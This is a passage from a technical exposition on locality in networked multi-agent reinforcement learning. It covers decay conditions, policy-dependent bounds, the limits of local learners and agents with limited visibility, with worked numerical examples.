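$$\frac{12L^2c\,\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^5}\,\rho^{\kappa+1},$$

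where $L$ limits how sharply the policies respond to their parameters. With $L=1$, rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this term falls below 0.1 only at a radius of 176 links.

Many variables within the radius may also be irrelevant. In *Causality Meets Locality*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025) learn from data which variables affect which. They start from the variables that directly affect an agent's reward and trace the dependencies back for $\kappa$ steps. Dropping all other state variables at most doubles the error bound. Offsetting a doubling at a discount factor of 0.9 raises the radius in the table from 43 to 50.

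The main aim is to reuse policies in new environments. The environments differ in a few hidden parameters for each agent, and the policies take estimates of these parameters as inputs. After training in several environments, the agents need only a few trial runs to estimate the parameters of a new one. In tests on two benchmarks, this worked much better than learning from scratch. However, all the environments must share a pattern of dependencies. The method could adapt traffic lights to heavier traffic, but the theory doesn't cover a city with a different road layout.

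### When later rewards count as much as earlier ones

Some systems run indefinitely, and their operators care about the average reward per step. The value of a starting situation is then the total amount by which the rewards that follow it exceed the long-run average. Later rewards are not discounted, so a change that arrives late matters as much as one that arrives early.

Suppose agents stand in a line and each copies the state its left neighbour had one step before, while the leftmost agent draws 0 or 1 at random. An agent earns 1 whenever its state is 1. If we change the starting state of the agent 50 links to the left of a given agent, the change reaches that agent after 50 steps and alters its value by 1. A change 500 links away would also alter its value by 1.

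Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, give a condition that rules this out. Let $C_{ij}$ be the largest change in the distribution of agent $i$'s next state, in total variation distance, that a change in agent $j$'s current state can cause. For $j=i$, the agent's own action may change as well. If

$$\sum_j C_{ij}\le\rho<1\quad\text{for every agent } i,$$

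then exponential decay holds with $c=\bar r/(1-\rho)$. To prove this, they compare two runs of the network whose starting situations agree within $\kappa$ links of agent $i$. The distributions of agent $i$'s state are identical up to step $\kappa$. At any later step $t$ they differ by at most $\rho^t$, because each step multiplies the largest difference by at most $\rho$. Adding up $\bar r\rho^t$ from step $\kappa+1$ onwards gives the bound.

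Suppose an agent's own state and action can shift its next state by 0.4, and each of its two neighbours can shift it by 0.1. Then $\rho=0.6$, and a radius of six links keeps the error below 0.1. With discounted rewards, the decay rate becomes $\gamma\rho$. At a discount factor of 0.9, the condition cuts the radius for these agents from 43 links to four.

The street of houses does not meet this condition, even if every house has its own firefighter. An unattended house can stay at the same fire level with probability 1, which gave the street a mixing rate of zero and here makes $C_{ii}=1$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so values on the street might still decay.

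Decay makes a policy easier to evaluate, but finding the best policy can still be hard. Qu and colleagues give an example in which each agent in a network chooses a colour and earns 1 if its colour differs from those of all its neighbours. The best possible average is 1 exactly when the network has a valid colouring, and deciding whether it has one is NP-hard for three or more colours. Decay holds in this example because each agent's value depends only on its immediate neighbours, so the difficulty lies entirely in the search for good colours. The example is therefore not evidence that decay can't hold in general, although Qu and colleagues take it as such.

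### A condition that depends on the policy

The row-sum condition assumes the worst about every action, including actions the agents may rarely choose. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, take the policy into account. If $C^\pi$ is the matrix of effects between agents under policy $\pi$, they prove that, entry by entry,

$$C^\pi\le E^s+E^a\,\Pi(\pi).$$

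The matrix $E^s$ measures how much a change in one agent's state can shift each agent's next state when the actions stay the same. $E^a$ measures the same effect for a change in one agent's action, and $\Pi(\pi)$ measures how strongly the agents' choices depend on the states.

Suppose agent 2's next state always copies agent 1's last action. Under a worst-case test, agent 1's effect on agent 2 is 1, the largest possible value. But if agent 1 chooses action 1 with probability 0.55 in one state and 0.45 in the other, its state can change the distribution of agent 2's next state by only 0.1.

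A designer can therefore strengthen the decay by making the policies less responsive. Many learning methods choose actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. The entries of $\Pi(\pi)$ are then at most $L/(2\tau)$, where $L$ is now the largest effect of one agent's state on a score. Doubling the temperature halves this limit, but it also makes the actions more random, which usually lowers the reward.

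Chakraborty and colleagues also replace the row-sum test with a weaker one, which requires only that the spectral radius of the matrix on the right (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1. In their example, each of two agents affects its own next state by 0.6, and agent 1 also affects agent 2 by 0.6. One row sum is 1.2, so the row-sum test fails, but the spectral radius is only 0.6.

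The new test can be misleading in large networks. The line of copying agents passes it with a spectral radius of 0 because every change eventually leaves the end of the line, yet changes cross the line at full strength. The theorem allows for this through a constant in its error bound, which must be at least $2^{19}$, or about 524,000, for 20 copying agents and a decay rate of 0.5. The theorem also gives a bound that sums the powers of the matrix, which is a safer guide to the neighborhood radius than the spectral radius is.

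### What local learners can miss

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, examine why such learners are usually guaranteed only to converge to stationary points. One reason is the coordination problem, in which methods that improve one agent at a time get stuck. In their example, two agents earn 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 otherwise. If each starts with a probability below 1/3 of choosing $a$, gradient learning leads both to $b$. A central learner that adjusts the probabilities of joint actions does not get stuck this way.

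In their second example, agent 2's state is left, right or middle, and the team earns 1 whenever it is left or right. Agent 1 can't see this state but moves it by choosing "left" or "right". When the state is left or right, the matching choice keeps it there and the opposite choice moves it to the middle. From the middle, it moves to the side agent 1 chooses. If agent 1 picks each side half the time, the gradient is zero and the average reward is 2/3. Choosing left a quarter of the time would earn 10/13, or about 0.77.

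This proves that a policy with zero gradient may not even be a best response. It is weaker evidence of a problem for learning in practice, because the 50–50 policy is the worst one available. After any small deviation from it, the gradient points towards always choosing the same side, which earns 1.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a learner can reach the global optimum if it maximises a different objective, which includes a bonus for entropy that rewards random choices. If the bonus is large enough, this objective has only one peak. However, the bonus can greatly reduce the average reward. In the coordination game, an entropy bonus with weight 1 leads each agent to choose $a$ about 80% of the time, for an average reward of 1.33. With weight 2, each agent chooses $a$ about 60% of the time and the average reward is 0.88, less than at the local optimum the bonus was meant to avoid.

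Their experiments show that a larger radius can lower the reward when the learner has limited capacity. They simulated up to 64 machines that affect their neighbours' wear, and each agent estimated values from a fixed number of features. When the machines were in a line and each agent used 16 features, the reward per agent was 0.676 at a radius of one link but 0.392 at a radius of three. With 32 features, the larger radius did as well. On grids, radii of two and three links needed 64 features to match a radius of one.

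### Agents that move in and out of view

Robots and drones have no fixed network, since their neighbours change as they move. *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (DeWeese and Qu, 2024) models agents that travel at most one unit per step and don't affect one another's movements. Two agents can affect each other's rewards, for example by colliding, only when they are within a distance $R$ of each other. Agents within a larger distance $V$, called the visibility, can communicate and relay messages, so a group of linked agents knows the exact states of all its members and chooses their actions jointly.

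Two agents in different groups are more than $V$ apart, and the gap shrinks by at most two units per step. They therefore can't affect each other's rewards during the next

$$c=\Big\lfloor\frac{V-R}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

steps. If each group plans only that far ahead, it can ignore the others without losing anything within the plan. All later rewards together are worth at most $\gamma^{c+1}\tilde r/(1-\gamma)$, where $\tilde r$ is the largest absolute team reward in one step.

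DeWeese and Qu analyse three policies based on this idea and compare each with the best policy of a controller that sees every agent.

| Policy | How each group chooses its actions | Largest loss |
|---|---|---:|
| First-step | plans $c$ steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again | $\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma}\gamma^{c+1}\tilde r$ |
| Cutoff | assumes that agents which lose contact never meet again | $\dfrac{2-\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\gamma^{c+1}\tilde r$ |
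| Amalgam | acts optimally as if no other agents existed | $\dfrac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\gamma^{c+1}\tilde r$ |

The loss shrinks exponentially as visibility grows. With $R=1$ and $\tilde r=1$, the first-step policy is guaranteed to lose less than 0.1 at a visibility of 11 if the discount factor is 0.5, and at 101 if it is 0.9. The other two policies have weaker guarantees but can do better in practice because they look further ahead.

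No policy with the same view can do much better in the worst case. For each visibility in an increasing series, DeWeese and Qu construct a problem in which every such policy loses at least $\gamma^{c+2}\tilde r/(2(1-\gamma))$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\tilde r = 1$, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 therefore requires $c \ge 36$, while the first-step policy needs $c = 50$.

Limited visibility also reduces computation, since a planner needs values only for groups that can form. The reduction disappears if all the agents gather in one place, because they then form a single large group.

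### When visibility is short

A robot's sensors often have a fixed, short range. With $V=3$, $R=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the first-step policy's loss is only guaranteed to be at most 16.2, while no two policies can differ in value by more than 20. *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (DeWeese and Qu, 2025) reports that the earlier policies often get stuck when sensing range is short because the agents forget everyone they can't see. For example, a robot may back away from another to avoid a collision, lose sight of it, and then move forward again.

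Their remedy is to plan as if visibility were greater and fill in the missing agents with guesses. A group may assume that nobody else is nearby, place other agents at random, or estimate where agents it saw earlier have gone. Even if the guesses are wrong, the loss still shrinks exponentially with the real visibility, as long as they don't contradict what the group sees. But the bound has much larger constants. At a discount factor of 0.9, it is more than 50 times the bound for the first-step policy, so it can't explain any improvement at short range.

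The evidence for an improvement comes from 11 grid simulations, most of them without randomness. Policies that remembered other agents did better than the cutoff and amalgam policies in most of the simulations and no longer got stuck, though their memory was misleading in some special cases. If movements are predictable and all agents start in view, each agent can work out where the others are at all times. The policy then approaches the fully observed optimum as the planning radius and horizon grow, however short the actual visibility range is. The formal statement of this result omits the assumption that movements are predictable, but the argument depends on it.

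### Distant agents and noisy sensors

The theorems differ in what the agents can see and in what they take as the standard of comparison.

| Result | What an agent sees when it acts | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted learning, Qu and colleagues | its own state | a stationary point among local policies |
| Average-reward learning, Qu and colleagues | its own state | a stationary point among local policies |
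| Smaller sets of variables, Liang and colleagues | its own and its neighbours' states | the exact value of the same policy |
| Policy-dependent decay, Chakraborty and colleagues | any chosen set of agents' states | none, as it bounds effects under a given policy |
| Entropy bonus, Zhang and colleagues | its own state | the best local policy for reward plus bonus |
| Moving agents, DeWeese and Qu | the states of its group | the global optimum with everything visible |
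| Moving agents with memory, DeWeese and Qu | the states of its group and past sightings | the global optimum with everything visible |

In every row, the agent sees its own state exactly, and observability is partial because it can't see distant agents. The firefighters in the earlier sections, by contrast, have noisy sensors and can't be sure whether the house in front of them is burning.

The argument about travel time still works with noisy sensors if each reading depends only on its own agent's state and action, because a distant change still needs one step per link to arrive. The discounted bound therefore holds for any fixed policy, even one that uses the agent's whole history. But with noisy sensors an agent has to infer its own state, and a distant agent may have evidence about it. This is why the agents in the two rooms with matching tigers do better when they share what they hear,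 even though events in one room don't affect the other.
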